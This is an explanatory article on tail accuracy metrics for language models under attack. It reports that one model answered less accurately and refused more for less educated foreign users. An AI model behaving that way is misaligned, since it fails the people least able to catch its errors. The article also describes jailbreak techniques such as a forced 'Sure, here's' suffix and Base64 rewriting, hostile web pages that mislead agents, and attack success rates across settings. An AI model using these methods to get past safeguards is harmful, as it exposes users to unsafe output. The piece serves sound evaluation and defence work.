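# Worst-group and bottom-quartile accuracy of language models under adversarial input

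## When the average is the wrong summary of attacked accuracy

Worst-group accuracy and bottom-quartile accuracy are two scores for language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Evaluators usually give a model a long list of questions and report its average accuracy. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on the labelled group of questions that the model handles worst, which might be questions about medicine or questions from users with little English. Bottom-quartile accuracy is the average over the quarter of the questions on which the model does worst, whatever those questions have in common. The term "bottom-quartile accuracy" has no settled meaning in the literature, although averages over a worst fraction of cases are familiar from finance. Both scores are "tail" scores, because they describe the bad end of a model's results. They matter most when someone wants the model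 to fail, because an attacker has no reason to spread their effort evenly over a test.

### Items, attacks and groups

A test is made up of *items*, each of which is a question or request with a rule for judging the answer right or wrong. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 published tests of language models and found that 81.3% used exact matching against a known answer for at least some of the scoring, and 17.1% relied at least partly on a second language model as judge.

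A *variant* is an altered form of a test item, such as a paraphrase. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so an evaluator may also give a model the same wording several times. The *item success rate* is the share of attempts at an item, across all variants and repeats, that count as correct, and *mean accuracy* is the average of these rates over the whole test. Mean accuracy is called *clean accuracy* on unaltered input and *attacked accuracy* on adversarial input, which is input that someone wrote or changed to make the model fail.

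An attacker can change the wording of a question but keep its meaning by adding typos, swapping in synonyms or paraphrasing. In *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Large Language Models*, Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) did this with access to the models' internals. They calculated which word in a text most influenced the model's error, listed possible replacements, discarded those that changed the meaning too much, substituted the one that increased the error most, and repeated the process. Google's T5-11b classified 91.2% of IMDB film reviews correctly before the attack and 31.0% after it.

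An attacker can also leave the question unchanged and add distracting text around it, such as an irrelevant sentence in a passage. *The Synthetic Web* (2026) describes a more elaborate attack. Language agents (models that look things up and act on their own) answer questions using a small artificial web, which has an ordinary version and a hostile one that the researchers curated to work against the agents. GPT-5, an OpenAI model that newer ones have since overtaken, answered 65.1% of questions correctly on the ordinary version and 18.2% on the hostile one.

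A *jailbreak* alters a harmful request so that a model trained to decline it complies instead. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples: adding a suffix that instructs the model to begin its answer with "Sure, here's", and rewriting the request in Base64, a code that turns text into strings of letters and digits. The correct response to these requests is a refusal, so accuracy is the share that the model declines. A model that declined everything would score 100%, so evaluators also need harmless requests in the test. *Robustness in Large Language Models*, a survey by Kumar and Mishra (2025), treats a high refusal rate on harmless requests as a fault in its own right.

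Results are often reported as an *attack success rate*, the share of attacked items on which the model fails or, in a safety test, gives an unsafe response. This should equal 100% minus attacked accuracy, but usage varies. T5-11b failed on 69.0% of the attacked film reviews, yet Yang and colleagues give the attack success rate as 66.0%, because they count only the reviews that the model had classified correctly before the attack ((91.2 − 31.0) / 91.2). For the same model on a set of news articles, they give 15.3%, which is 100% minus its attacked accuracy of 84.7%. The method they used for the film reviews would give 8.1%, so what looks like an easy mistake nearly doubles the figure.

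Falls in accuracy are similarly ambiguous, because which model looks more fragile depends on how the fall is measured. On the hostile web, GPT-5 lost more percentage points than the older GPT-4o (46.9 against 23.4) but a smaller proportion of its clean accuracy (72% against 86%). *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence* (2025) and other papers call this proportion the performance drop rate. All of these figures are averages over the items or comparisons between two such averages, so they don't show which questions the model gets wrong.

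Worst-group and bottom-quartile accuracy break results down more finely than the average does. A *group* is a set of items that share a label, such as a topic, a type of user or a category of harm, and the evaluator fixes the labels before testing. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy of any group. Bottom-quartile accuracy is computed from the success rate of each item, without labels.

### Two models with the same average

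Suppose that, under attack, Model A has an 80% chance of answering each item correctly, while Model B has a 95% chance on four fifths of the items and a 20% chance on the rest. B's mean accuracy is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 20% = 80%, the same as A's, so a table of mean attacked accuracies would show them as equal.

A and B have the same average accuracy only when one fifth of requests go to B's weak items. If a share q of requests goes to those items, B succeeds on 20q + 95(1 − q) = 95 − 75q percent of all requests, while A stays at 80% for every q.

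| Share of traffic on B's weak fifth (q) | Accuracy of A | Accuracy of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 95% |
| 10% | 80% | 87.5% |
| 20% | 80% | 80% |
| 50% | 80% | 57.5% |
| 100% | 80% | 20% |

Worst-group and bottom-quartile accuracy distinguish the two models even when q is unknown. If B's weak items share a label, its worst-group accuracy is 20%, compared with 80% for A. B's bottom-quartile accuracy is 35%, because the worst quarter includes all the weak items, which are a fifth of the total, and a few strong ones.

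Model A is hardly safe. An attacker with ten independent tries at any one item would cause at least one failure with probability 1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89. Scores that count each attempt separately don't show this, whether they average over all the items or only the worst ones.

### Why report a tail

An attacker can choose q, and one who wants B to fail will send only items from the weak fifth, where B is right 20% of the time. If those items share a topic, a few probes per topic will usually be enough to find it, because B is right 95% of the time elsewhere.

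Chouldechova and colleagues formalize this point. They treat an attack success rate as an estimate of an underlying probability, which is defined only relative to a threat model with three parts: a criterion for success, a distribution over attackers' goals, and the conditions attackers work under, such as their resources and information. They focus on when two attack success rates are comparable, but the definition also matters here because weighting test items equally fixes the distribution over goals. For model B, equal weighting sets q at 0.2, quite possibly without anyone having considered whether attackers behave that way.

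Even when nobody means harm, q may be unknown. Suppose a company launches model B in a new country and the share of requests resembling its weak fifth rises from 20% to 50%. The mean from the original test would then overstate accuracy by 22.5 points. Published tests may be a poor guide to the mix of requests a model will receive. In the review by Bean and colleagues, 27.0% of the tests drew at least some items from datasets that happened to be at hand, and only 17.1% used any random sampling from a defined space of tasks.

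If accuracy within each group stays the same, overall accuracy cannot fall below worst-group accuracy, however the mix of groups changes. This is because overall accuracy is an average of the groups' accuracies, weighted by each group's share of the traffic, and a weighted average cannot be lower than the smallest value in it. The mean alone gives no such lower bound, even when accuracy within each group is stable. That stability is a strong assumption, since new users may bring harder questions on the same topic and new attackers may bring better attacks.

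The last reason is that an average can hide errors that fall mostly on one group of users. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) put a short biography of an invented or anonymised user before multiple-choice questions to see whether the answers changed. On SciQ, a set of science exam questions, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus scored 95.6% with no biography, 94.1% when the biography described a highly educated American, 94.8% for a highly educated Iranian, 91.7% for an American with little education, and 69.3% for an Iranian with little education. The plain average of the five scores is 89.1%, which would look like a small loss. If only one request in a hundred came from the less educated Iranian, the overall figure would fall by about a quarter of a point.

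The authors worry that misinformation would reach the people "least able to identify it". A chemist who receives a wrong answer about chemistry may notice and complain to the developer. A person with little schooling who asks because they do not know the answer may believe what they are told. If so, user complaints will not reveal the errors that the average leaves out. This is an inference, since the experiment had no real users and could not measure their ability to catch errors. Some of the failures were refusals, which users can see. Across both question sets, Claude refused 10.9% of questions when the biography described a less educated foreign user, against 3.6% with no biography.

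There are other reasons not to rely on the exact numbers. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and Poole-Dayan and colleagues accept that their generated biographies lean towards caricature. In another of their experiments, with differently worded biographies, Claude's score for less educated Iranians was about 80% instead of 69%. GPT-4 showed no significant differences in the comparison above. Their split of TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, is more useful beyond this study. It separates 437 "adversarial" items, which target a known weakness of models, from 380 that do not. GPT-4 and Meta's Llama 3 did significantly worse for less educated users on the adversarial items only, so testing those two models on the ordinary questions alone would have missed that gap. But GPT-4 did significantly worse for a highly educated user who was not a native English speaker on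 the ordinary questions only. Claude showed no clear difference between the two kinds of item.

### The case for the mean

The mean is still the correct forecast when the evaluator knows the mix of requests and all failures are equally harmful. In that case, choosing a model by its tail score can lead to more failures. If B's accuracy on its strong items rose from 95% to 97%, its mean would rise to 81.6%. Over a million requests in the test's own mix, B would then fail 184,000 times and A 200,000 times. A buyer who chose A for its better tail would accept 16,000 extra failures, with no benefit unless the mix changed or failures on the weak fifth were worse than the others.

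The mean also uses all the data. With 1,000 items and one attempt at each, the standard error (the typical size of the sampling error) of an accuracy of 80% is about 1.3 percentage points. B's weak fifth has only 200 items, so the standard error of its accuracy is about 2.8 points. Scores that reach further into the tail are less reliable still, because fewer observations support them. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026) describes an attempt to estimate the tail index, a number for how quickly extreme outcomes thin out, from the toxicity of four models' responses. The protocol had five checks, fixed in advance, and with both families of toxicity scorer the analysis failed a check before it could test whether the models' tails differed in shape. That result should not count too heavily against bottom-quartile accuracy, which averages over a full quarter of the items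 and makes no claim about the shape of rare extremes, though it too rests on fewer observations than the mean.

Groups bring a problem of their own, because somebody has to draw them. Cut the 1,000 items into fifty groups of twenty, and model A, which has no weak spot whatever, will typically show a worst group near 60% by luck alone. Or label the items by the length of the question, so that B's weak fifth spreads evenly over all the groups, and B's worst-group accuracy comes out near 80%. A developer who wanted to flatter a model, or a critic who wanted to embarrass one, could do either. The mean is the same however anyone slices the test. (It is not immune to other choices. As *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) points out, an accuracy in the form of 1 minus the attack success rate depends on which family of attacks the tester tried and on what counted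 as a success. Tail scores inherit both problems.)

Average accuracy counts every failure equally, even when some do much more harm than others. *ERRORQUAKE* (2026) gives the example of a model that cites the wrong publication date and one that invents an entire judicial opinion, each of which adds one to the error count. The study compared the severity of errors across 21 models, or 210 pairs. In 85 pairs, the two models had error rates within five percentage points of each other but clearly different distributions of severity, based on scores that humans had agreed on. With a language model as the only judge, the number was 31. Equal accuracy is therefore weak evidence of equal harm. Bottom-quartile accuracy does not necessarily solve this problem, because it ranks items by how often the model fails on them, and a rare but ruinous error can fall among the items with high success rates.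 When failures differ in harm, evaluators should weight the items by harm or use harm categories as the groups.

The choice of lead summary depends mostly on who controls the traffic. A firm that runs an internal help desk, with a year of logs and staff who notice wrong answers, knows its mix of requests and should judge a model by its mean accuracy. The mean also suits untargeted adversarial input, such as typing errors and clumsy phrasings, because the firm can count how often it arrives, provided the resulting errors do little harm. A public chatbot that has to refuse requests for weapon instructions should be judged on the requests where it is weakest, because attackers choose what to ask and share what works. A launch among unfamiliar users falls between these cases. There, worst-group accuracy is the more useful tail score if the evaluator can name the groups whose share of traffic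 might grow. Otherwise, bottom-quartile accuracy has the advantage that it doesn't require named groups.

When the mix of inputs is known but failures are very rare, a test on that mix will contain too few failures to estimate their rate, and a deliberate search will find some without revealing how common they are. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) proposes a method for this case, RARETRAP, which starts from a fixed reference distribution of prompts. It estimates how often a prompt from that distribution passes a mild threshold of bad behaviour, then how often those prompts pass a stricter one, and so on. Multiplying these rates gives the probability of the extreme event, so three stages of one in ten would give one in a thousand. The paper applied the method to responses that consume excessive resources, in ten open-weight models and two frontier ones. RARETRAP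 estimates how probable a severe failure is, which neither tail score does, and like the mean it needs a distribution that attackers have not chosen.

### What robustness research reports now

Researchers mostly report averages, even in work on deliberate attacks, where averaging is least justified. Kumar and Mishra's survey of metrics includes accuracy drop, attack success rate, refusal rate, accuracy on data unlike the training data, and the increase in hallucinations (confident falsehoods) under stress. These are all averages over items or differences between such averages. Consistency rate, which measures how often a model gives the same answer to different phrasings, is an average over pairs of answers. Expected calibration error, which compares a model's confidence with its actual accuracy, is a weighted average over bands of confidence. The survey lists neither worst-group accuracy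 nor accuracy on the worst quarter of items.

Two entries come close. The first, which the survey lists under fairness, compares attack success rates, refusal rates or accuracy across demographic groups while the model is under adversarial pressure. This needs the same data as worst-group accuracy, but it measures the gap between groups, which is zero if every group does equally badly. The second is SCORE, a framework that reruns existing tests with ten phrasings of each prompt, five random seeds or shuffled answer options, and reports the lowest and highest accuracy across the reruns. Each rerun's accuracy is still a mean over all the items, so model B would get similar results to model A if B's weak fifth stayed weak under every phrasing.

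Nobody seems to have counted how many tests report a tail score. Bean and colleagues recorded how each of their 445 tests scored its answers, but did not separate means from tail scores. Only 16.0% of the tests used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so most of the field makes no use of the mean's main advantage, its well-understood sampling error. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* opens by stating that "almost every benchmark" of safety or quality reports a mean, and individual papers support this. *Benchmarking Reasoning Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025) defines accuracy as correct answers over total answers, and robustness partly as the difference between two such figures. In the neighbouring field of models that control robots, *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) calls attack success rate the standard metric for adversarial attacks.

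The exceptions take the worst over different things. *SHARP* (2026), which measures social harms in models' responses, ranks models mainly by their average outcome on the worst 5% of prompts, a measure called conditional value at risk. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026), a test of models that read images, warns that mean accuracy can mask tail failures and reports the largest drop across 133 ways of corrupting an image, though each drop is itself a difference between two averages over questions. *Adversarial Attack Classification and Robustness Testing for Large Language Models for Code* (2025) grades a model on each programming task by its worst result across the altered versions of the prompt.

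## Choosing what to take the worst of: items, groups, attacks or samples

Researchers use "worst-case accuracy" for different calculations. In *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022) altered each test question in several ways, took the model's lowest score on each question, and averaged those scores. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) use "worst-case" for the accuracy over all questions under the single alteration that lowered it most. On one set of safety results from 2026, the first method gives 0% and the second gives 19%.

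### Rows, columns and cells

All of these scores are computed from the same table, which has a row for each item and a column for each variant. Each cell holds the share of repeated samples that were correct. The invented example below has five items, three variants and one sample per cell, so every cell is either 1 (correct) or 0 (incorrect).

| | Variant 1 | Variant 2 | Variant 3 | Item success rate | Lowest cell in the row |
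|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100% | 1 |
| Item 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 67% | 0 |
| Item 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 67% | 0 |
| Item 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 67% | 0 |
| Item 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 33% | 0 |
| Average | 80% | 80% | 40% | 67% | 20% |

Mean accuracy is the average of all fifteen cells, 67%. *Worst-variant accuracy* is the lowest column average, 40% under variant 3. *Per-item worst accuracy* is the average of each row's lowest cell. It is 20% here because item 1 is the only item the model gets right under all three variants.

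Each number is the accuracy to expect against a different kind of attacker. The model will be right 67% of the time against someone who picks variants at random. Someone who uses one trick on every question can lower that to 40% if it happens to be the most effective one. Someone who can try every variant on every question, and can tell when one has worked, will lower it to 20%.

Worst-group and bottom-quartile accuracy concern weak rows rather than weak columns. Both normally average over the variants first. In the example, the weakest row is item 5, with a success rate of 33%.

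### Why the scores fall in a fixed order

Per-item worst accuracy is never higher than worst-variant accuracy, which is never higher than mean accuracy. This holds for any model and any attack, as long as all three are calculated from the same table of scores and weight every item and variant equally.

To prove this, let p(i, j) be the value in row i and column j, and let A(j) be the average of column j. Mean accuracy is the average of the A(j), and worst-variant accuracy is the smallest of them. The smallest of a set of numbers cannot be larger than their average, which proves the first half of the claim.

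For the other half, let j be any column. The lowest cell in row i is at most p(i, j), because p(i, j) is one of the cells in that row. This holds for every row, so the average of the row minimums is at most A(j). Since j could be any column, that average is also at most the smallest A(j), which is worst-variant accuracy.

When a model is sampled repeatedly, a stricter evaluator might count an item only if every sample under every variant is right. That score cannot exceed per-item worst accuracy, because an item's average under a variant cannot be lower than its worst sample under that variant.

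Mean accuracy equals worst-variant accuracy only when every variant lowers overall accuracy by the same amount. Worst-variant accuracy equals per-item worst accuracy only when one variant is the most damaging, or tied for most damaging, on every item. In the example, worst-variant and per-item worst accuracy differ because variant 3 causes the most errors overall, but the model gets item 3 right under variant 3 and wrong under variant 2.

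Per-item worst accuracy can be higher or lower than the success rate on the weakest item. Suppose that a model gets item 5 wrong under every variant and everything else right. Its per-item worst accuracy is 80%, while its success rate on the weakest item is 0%. In the table above, per-item worst accuracy is the lower of the two, at 20% compared with 33% for the weakest item. An evaluator therefore can't use a minimum over attacks, however strict, to find out how a model does on weak topics.

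### One attack in 36 settings

These scores can differ widely. In *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026) sent 100 harmful requests to three open-weight models, using one jailbreak attack in 36 settings, and used an automatic classifier to identify unsafe responses. On Mistral-7B, the attack success rate averaged 15.94% across the settings and reached 81% in the most successful setting. Each of the 100 requests drew an unsafe response in at least one setting. The table gives the results for all three models as rates of safe responses.

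| Model | Mean over 36 settings | Single most damaging setting | Requests handled safely in all 36 settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 84.1% | 19% | 0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 92.9% | 48% | 15% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97.3% | 83% | 57% |

Mistral-7B responded safely 84% of the time but gave at least one unsafe response to every request, so 84% and 0% are both accurate safety scores.

Maple and colleagues propose two measures to go alongside the usual attack success rate. *Union coverage* is the share of requests that draw an unsafe response in at least one of the tested settings, so it equals 100% minus per-item worst accuracy. The *variant sensitivity measure* compares the attacker's best setting with the average one:

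variant sensitivity = (best attack success rate − mean attack success rate) / best attack success rate

The gap between the highest figure and the average, divided by the highest, is 0 when every setting works equally well and approaches 1 when only one setting out of many works. For Mistral-7B it is (81 − 15.94) / 81 ≈ 0.80, because the headline figure of 81% is about five times the average of 15.94%.

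A weakness of variant sensitivity is that it depends on how many useless settings the tester includes. The attack on Mistral-7B never succeeded in 15 of the 36 settings. Without those 15, the mean attack success rate would rise from 15.9% to 27.3% and variant sensitivity would fall from 0.80 to 0.66, although neither the model nor the useful part of the attack would have changed. The best setting and union coverage would stay the same. Maple and colleagues ask researchers to list every setting they tried, with its success rate, and a reader who has that list can redo the calculation.

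Union coverage also needs careful interpretation. On Llama-3.1-8B, the best attack setting succeeded on 17% of requests, while 43% of requests succeeded in at least one setting. The paper treats such gaps as a sign that the settings complement each other, each working on requests where others fail. That may be so, but chance alone would also produce a gap. If each setting's successes had been spread randomly over the 100 requests, about 64% of the requests would have succeeded at least once. The observed 43% is lower, which suggests that most settings fail on some of the same requests. The experiment also collected only one response per request and setting, so it cannot separate the effect of a new setting from the effect of asking again. This hardly matters for a defender, since an attacker with 36 tries can exploit either.

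Maple and colleagues argue that the success rate of the best single setting leaves out everything an attacker gains by switching settings, though they accept that it correctly describes the strongest one. They are answering the objection that this rate is the right number to report because it is what an attacker can actually achieve. Switching can help even with only three settings. With a different attack on Mistral-7B, the best of three settings succeeded on 69% of requests and the three together on 88%. The objection is somewhat stronger where switching is difficult. A service that suspends accounts after a few suspicious requests may never face an attacker with 36 tries, so per-item worst accuracy is too pessimistic for it. All of these rates come from three small models and 100 requests, so they illustrate the arithmetic better than they describe the safety of current frontier systems.

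### When every variant has to be right

The strictest of these rules for variants has been in use since 2022, in much milder conditions. Liang and colleagues built HELM, a large suite of tests, and compared 30 language models on it. To measure robustness, they made small changes to each item, such as altered capitalisation and common misspellings, and scored the model on its worst performance across the versions. Where answers are either right or wrong, an item counts as correct only if the model answers every version correctly. They applied the same rule to fairness, with changes that rewrote a text in African American English or swapped terms that signal race or gender.

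On NarrativeQA, a set of questions about stories, this rule lowered the accuracy of a 530-billion-parameter model called TNLG v2 from 72.6%, the third-best of the 30 models, to 38.9%. This 34-point drop combines the damage from all the changes, and any one of them, such as a typing error, may have done much less. Liang and colleagues also state that they did not measure resistance to deliberate attacks, because imitating an attacker who adapts to the model's answers would have taken more queries than they could run.

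*On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models* (Cao, Cai and colleagues, 2024) applied the per-item minimum to ordinary rewording. Its test, RobustAlpacaEval, took a set of everyday requests and added ten paraphrases of each, which GPT-4 wrote and people then checked and corrected. The score was a win rate. A GPT-4 model compared each answer with one of its own and estimated the probability that the tested model's answer was better, so 50 means parity. Meta's Llama-2-70B-chat averaged 29.18 over the eleven wordings. It scored 9.38 on the worst wording of each request and 54.86, slightly better than GPT-4, on the best.

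This test has no worst-variant score, and no test built from paraphrases can have a meaningful one. The third paraphrase of one request has nothing in common with the third paraphrase of another, so an average over all the third paraphrases would mean nothing. Worst-variant accuracy makes sense only when the tester alters every item in the same way, such as by adding the same sentence or the same kind of typing error.

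Cao and colleagues tried several ways to identify the worst wording of a request without running the model on every wording, and none worked reliably. Only 2% of the worst wordings were shared by all the Llama models, and almost none by all seven models in the study, so a list of hard paraphrases collected on one model is a poor substitute for testing another directly. The probabilities that a model assigned to the words, a measure of how natural or familiar the wording was to it, did not reliably predict the score. When the researchers showed Llama-2-70B-chat the best and worst wordings of a request and asked which would help it answer better, it chose correctly 58.92% of the time, against 50% for guessing.

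One remedy that did raise the worst scores was to have the model choose each word by averaging its predictions over all eleven wordings of a request, so that it gave the same answer however the user phrased it. The worst score of Llama-2-70B-chat rose from 9.38 to 31.36, a little above its old average. But the 13-billion-parameter version scored 17.26, well below its old average of 23.97, and the method multiplies the computation required. Both results would count as large improvements if only the worst wording were measured.

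These models are old. Newer ones follow instructions better, but Romanou and colleagues found that they are still sensitive to wording. Brittlebench makes meaning-preserving changes to existing tests. A language-model judge and three human annotators checked samples of the altered questions, and 99.8% of the judged cases kept all the information needed to answer. Across six multiple-choice tests, the most damaging change to words or spacing lowered the score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 by an average of 6.5 points and that of GPT-5 by 9.3. Paraphrases lowered Claude's score by only 0.4 points and GPT-5's by 5.7. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so it might have done better with more. Step-by-step reasoning helped Claude only slightly, reducing its average loss on the most damaging changes from 2.79 points to 2.38.

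These losses can't be fairly compared with Llama-2's larger fall from 29 to 9, because Romanou and colleagues looked for the worst column and Cao and colleagues for the worst cell in each row. On the same data, the second method can only give the same or a lower result. The Brittlebench figures are consistent with a much larger fall when someone can choose the wording separately for each question.

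Brittlebench does include a measure of how much the answers vary within rows. It splits the total variance of the cells around the overall mean into a part due to differences in difficulty between items and a part due to the model getting the same item right under one variant and wrong under another. The *brittleness score* is the second part divided by the total. In the invented table above, the score would be 80%, since four of the five items change with the wording. It was roughly half for most of the open-weight models and over a quarter for the commercial ones. With a single run per cell, the score also includes any randomness in the model's answers, so the researchers treat the part due to wording as an upper bound.

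Alterations that reduce average accuracy only slightly can still change how models rank. Among the six open-weight models, a single type of alteration changed the ranking in 63% of cases. Adding a few extra spaces to a test might therefore change which of several closely matched models a buyer chooses.

### Asking the same question again

An evaluator can also take the minimum across repeated samples without changing the prompt's wording. *Worst-of-k*, or worst@k, is the lowest score among k answers to the same prompt, averaged over prompts. For right-or-wrong questions, it is the share of items on which all k answers are right. *Beyond High-Entropy Exploration* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that the same 7-billion-parameter mathematics model scored 20.6% with k = 8, 17.4% with k = 16 and 13.4% with k = 32. With a different training method, the model scored 24.3% at k = 8 and 21.2%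 at k = 32, so the apparent benefit of that method was 3.7 points or 7.8 points depending on k.

The chance that a model answers an item correctly on all k attempts falls as k grows. If each attempt has a 90% chance of being correct and the attempts are independent, that chance is 0.9ᵏ, which is 35% for ten attempts and about 3% for 32.

Worst-of-k also favours models whose failures are concentrated, whereas worst-group accuracy penalises them. Models A and B both have a mean accuracy of 80%, but B's failures fall mostly on one fifth of the items. With k = 10, A scores 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 11%, while B scores about 0.8 × 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 48%, almost all of it from the other four fifths. Worst-of-k thus makes B look more than four times as reliable as A, despite B's weak fifth. The per-item minimum over variants behaves much the same way when each variant is a fresh chance to fail.

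*CARM* (2026), a paper on training models to reason, warns that worst-of-k mainly reflects the problems a model nearly always gets right and should not be taken for robustness to adversarial changes. In its example, one version of Qwen3.5-9B fell from 70.42% to 44.38% on competition mathematics as k grew to 16. The drop is useful evidence about the model's consistency, but the test involved no attack.

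Two laboratories using the same k may compute different scores from the same answers, depending on whether they draw with replacement. *CARM* draws k answers with replacement from a pool of 16, so an item with 15 right answers scores (15/16)¹⁶ ≈ 36% at k = 16. *A Novel Evaluation Benchmark for Medical LLMs* (2025) draws without replacement from ten answers to each of 60 cases. Applied to the pool of 16, that method would give the same item 0% at k = 16, because the draw would always include the wrong answer. At k = 8, the item would score 60% with replacement and 50% without.

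*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) repeats each task many times and measures unreliability as the difference between the 90th and 10th percentile scores. As the number of runs grows, the 10th percentile settles near a fixed value, whereas the minimum can keep falling. However, a percentile can miss a rare, severe failure. It also provides little information about items scored only as right or wrong, where the 10th percentile is either 0 or 1.

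### Why the number of variants belongs in the result

Minimums over variants also depend on the tester's effort. A new variant adds a column to the table, which can lower the smallest cell in a row or leave it unchanged, but cannot raise it. Worst-variant and per-item worst accuracy can therefore only fall or stay level as the tester tries more variants on the same items. Cao and colleagues measured this effect for Llama-2-70B-chat by averaging the worst score over every possible subset of the eleven wordings.

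| Wordings per request | Worst score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 29.18 |
| 2 | 21.01 |
| 3 | 17.48 |
| 6 | 12.85 |
| 10 | 9.93 |
| 11 | 9.38 |

The second wording lowers the score by 8.2 points and the eleventh lowers it by about half a point. Cao and colleagues conclude that the score levels off and that ten paraphrases are enough. The drops do get smaller, but the eleventh wording still lowers the remaining score by more than 5%, so 9.38 is better read as the worst of eleven wordings than as the model's lowest possible score.

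The lowest accuracy across tested attacks is only an upper limit on true worst-case accuracy, the accuracy that would remain if an attacker could use every allowed input. The tested variants are only some of the allowed ones, and an untested variant could lower accuracy further. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) explain in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* that attacks can only establish an upper bound on robustness, and that a lower bound requires a mathematical guarantee covering all inputs within stated limits.

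Testing alterations one at a time may miss failures caused by combinations. When Romanou and colleagues applied two alterations in succession to questions for the model Qwen3-8B, accuracy fell by up to about 45%, far more than under single alterations, and their order mattered. A table with one column per alteration omits these pairs. A deliberate attacker can also write new variants in response to the model's answers. These variants can't be listed in advance as columns, so the number to report is how many queries the attacker could make per item.

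The upper limit holds exactly only when each cell contains the model's true success rate. Cells based on one or two samples are noisy, and taking the minimum selects the unlucky ones. Suppose an item has a true success rate of 90% under each of ten variants. With one sample per variant, there is a 65% chance that at least one answer is wrong and the item scores zero, even though no variant lowered the success rate. That zero is a fair result when the concern is an attacker who needs to succeed only once, but it is a sampling artefact when used to claim that rewording damages the model. More samples per cell would remove most of this artefact.

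A worst-case score is hard to interpret unless it comes with the number of variants, the number of samples per variant and the rule for combining the results. It is also unfair to compare a model tested on fifty variants with one tested on ten. If the ten are among the fifty, the evaluator can compare both models on those ten; otherwise, the evaluator needs to retest both on a shared set.

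## Computing worst-group accuracy

Worst-group accuracy uses the same table of items and variants, but takes the minimum over groups of rows. Choosing the groups is harder than doing the arithmetic, and the same model can score 82% under one sensible grouping and 66% under another.

### The procedure

The evaluator assigns every item to a group before running the model. Someone who defines the groups after seeing the errors can put all the failures in a group of their own and report a worst-group accuracy of 0% for almost any model.

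Every group has to be tested with the same attack, the same variants, the same number of attempts per item and the same judge. If an item counts as failed once one attempt succeeds, a group with ten attempts per item will usually score lower than a group with three, even if the model is equally robust on both.

Next, the evaluator averages the item success rates within each group. If group g has n(g) items, and the test has N items in G groups, the formulas are:

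A(g) = (sum of the success rates of the items in g) / n(g)

mean accuracy = sum over all groups of [n(g) / N] × A(g)

equal-weighted group mean = (sum of all the A(g)) / G

worst-group accuracy = the smallest A(g)

The second formula gives the ordinary average over all items, provided that each item belongs to exactly one group.

Papers use different names for these quantities. *Compositional Risk Minimization* (2024) calls the equal-weighted mean "group balanced accuracy". *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), which compares 20 training methods on 12 datasets, calls it "adjusted accuracy". "Average accuracy" also has two meanings. *Compositional Risk Minimization* weights each group by its share of the test data, whereas *Controllable Prompt Tuning For Balancing Group Distributional Robustness* (2024) weights it by its share of the training data. The latter paper recommends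 also reporting the equal-weighted mean, because large groups dominate the weighted one.

Finally, the evaluator reports the lowest A(g) with the group's name and size, for example "40% on medicine, from 50 items". A buyer needs the name to judge whether the weakness matters to them, and the size to know how much data supports the figure.

### A worked example

Imagine a test of 1,000 questions on four topics, with these results under attack:

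| Topic | Items | Share of test | Attacked accuracy | Points added to the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History | 600 | 60% | 90% | 54 |
| Science | 250 | 25% | 80% | 20 |
| Law | 100 | 10% | 70% | 7 |
| Medicine | 50 | 5% | 40% | 2 |

Mean accuracy is 54 + 20 + 7 + 2 = 83%. The equal-weighted mean is (90 + 80 + 70 + 40) / 4 = 70%. Medicine is the worst group, with 40% accuracy.

Medicine adds so little to the mean that a model that got every medical question wrong would still score 81%. If a developer raised accuracy on medicine from 40% to 60%, the mean would rise by one point, the equal-weighted mean by five and worst-group accuracy by twenty. Raising accuracy on medicine above 70% would not increase worst-group accuracy further, because law would then be the weakest group.

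The equal-weighted mean can also be higher than the ordinary one. In *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk* (2026), one version of Mistral-Large complied with 35.0% of 300 harmful requests from the HarmBench test, so its mean accuracy was 65.0%. Weighting the six categories equally gives 69.8%, because the two categories where it did worst, misinformation and cybercrime, were among the three largest. Worst-group accuracy was 27.7%, on the 65 misinformation requests.

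### Where the groups come from

Useful groups usually start from a suspicion about how the model might fail, such as by relying on a shortcut. In Waterbirds, a standard set of bird photographs, most waterbirds appear against water, so a model can do well by looking at the background and ignoring the bird. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (Jo, Kim and Chae, 2025) describes the usual way to expose this, which is to group examples by both the correct label and the misleading feature. The shortcut fails on two of the four resulting groups, waterbirds against land and landbirds against water. Grouping by type of bird alone would mix these failures with many more easy photographs. The smallest of the four groups has 56 of the 4,795 training images.

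The same design works for text. A model that classifies product reviews might treat the word "not" as a sign of a bad review and so misclassify "not bad at all". An attacker who discovers such a shortcut can add the misleading word, so a combination of word and label that is rare in the test may be the most common one under attack.

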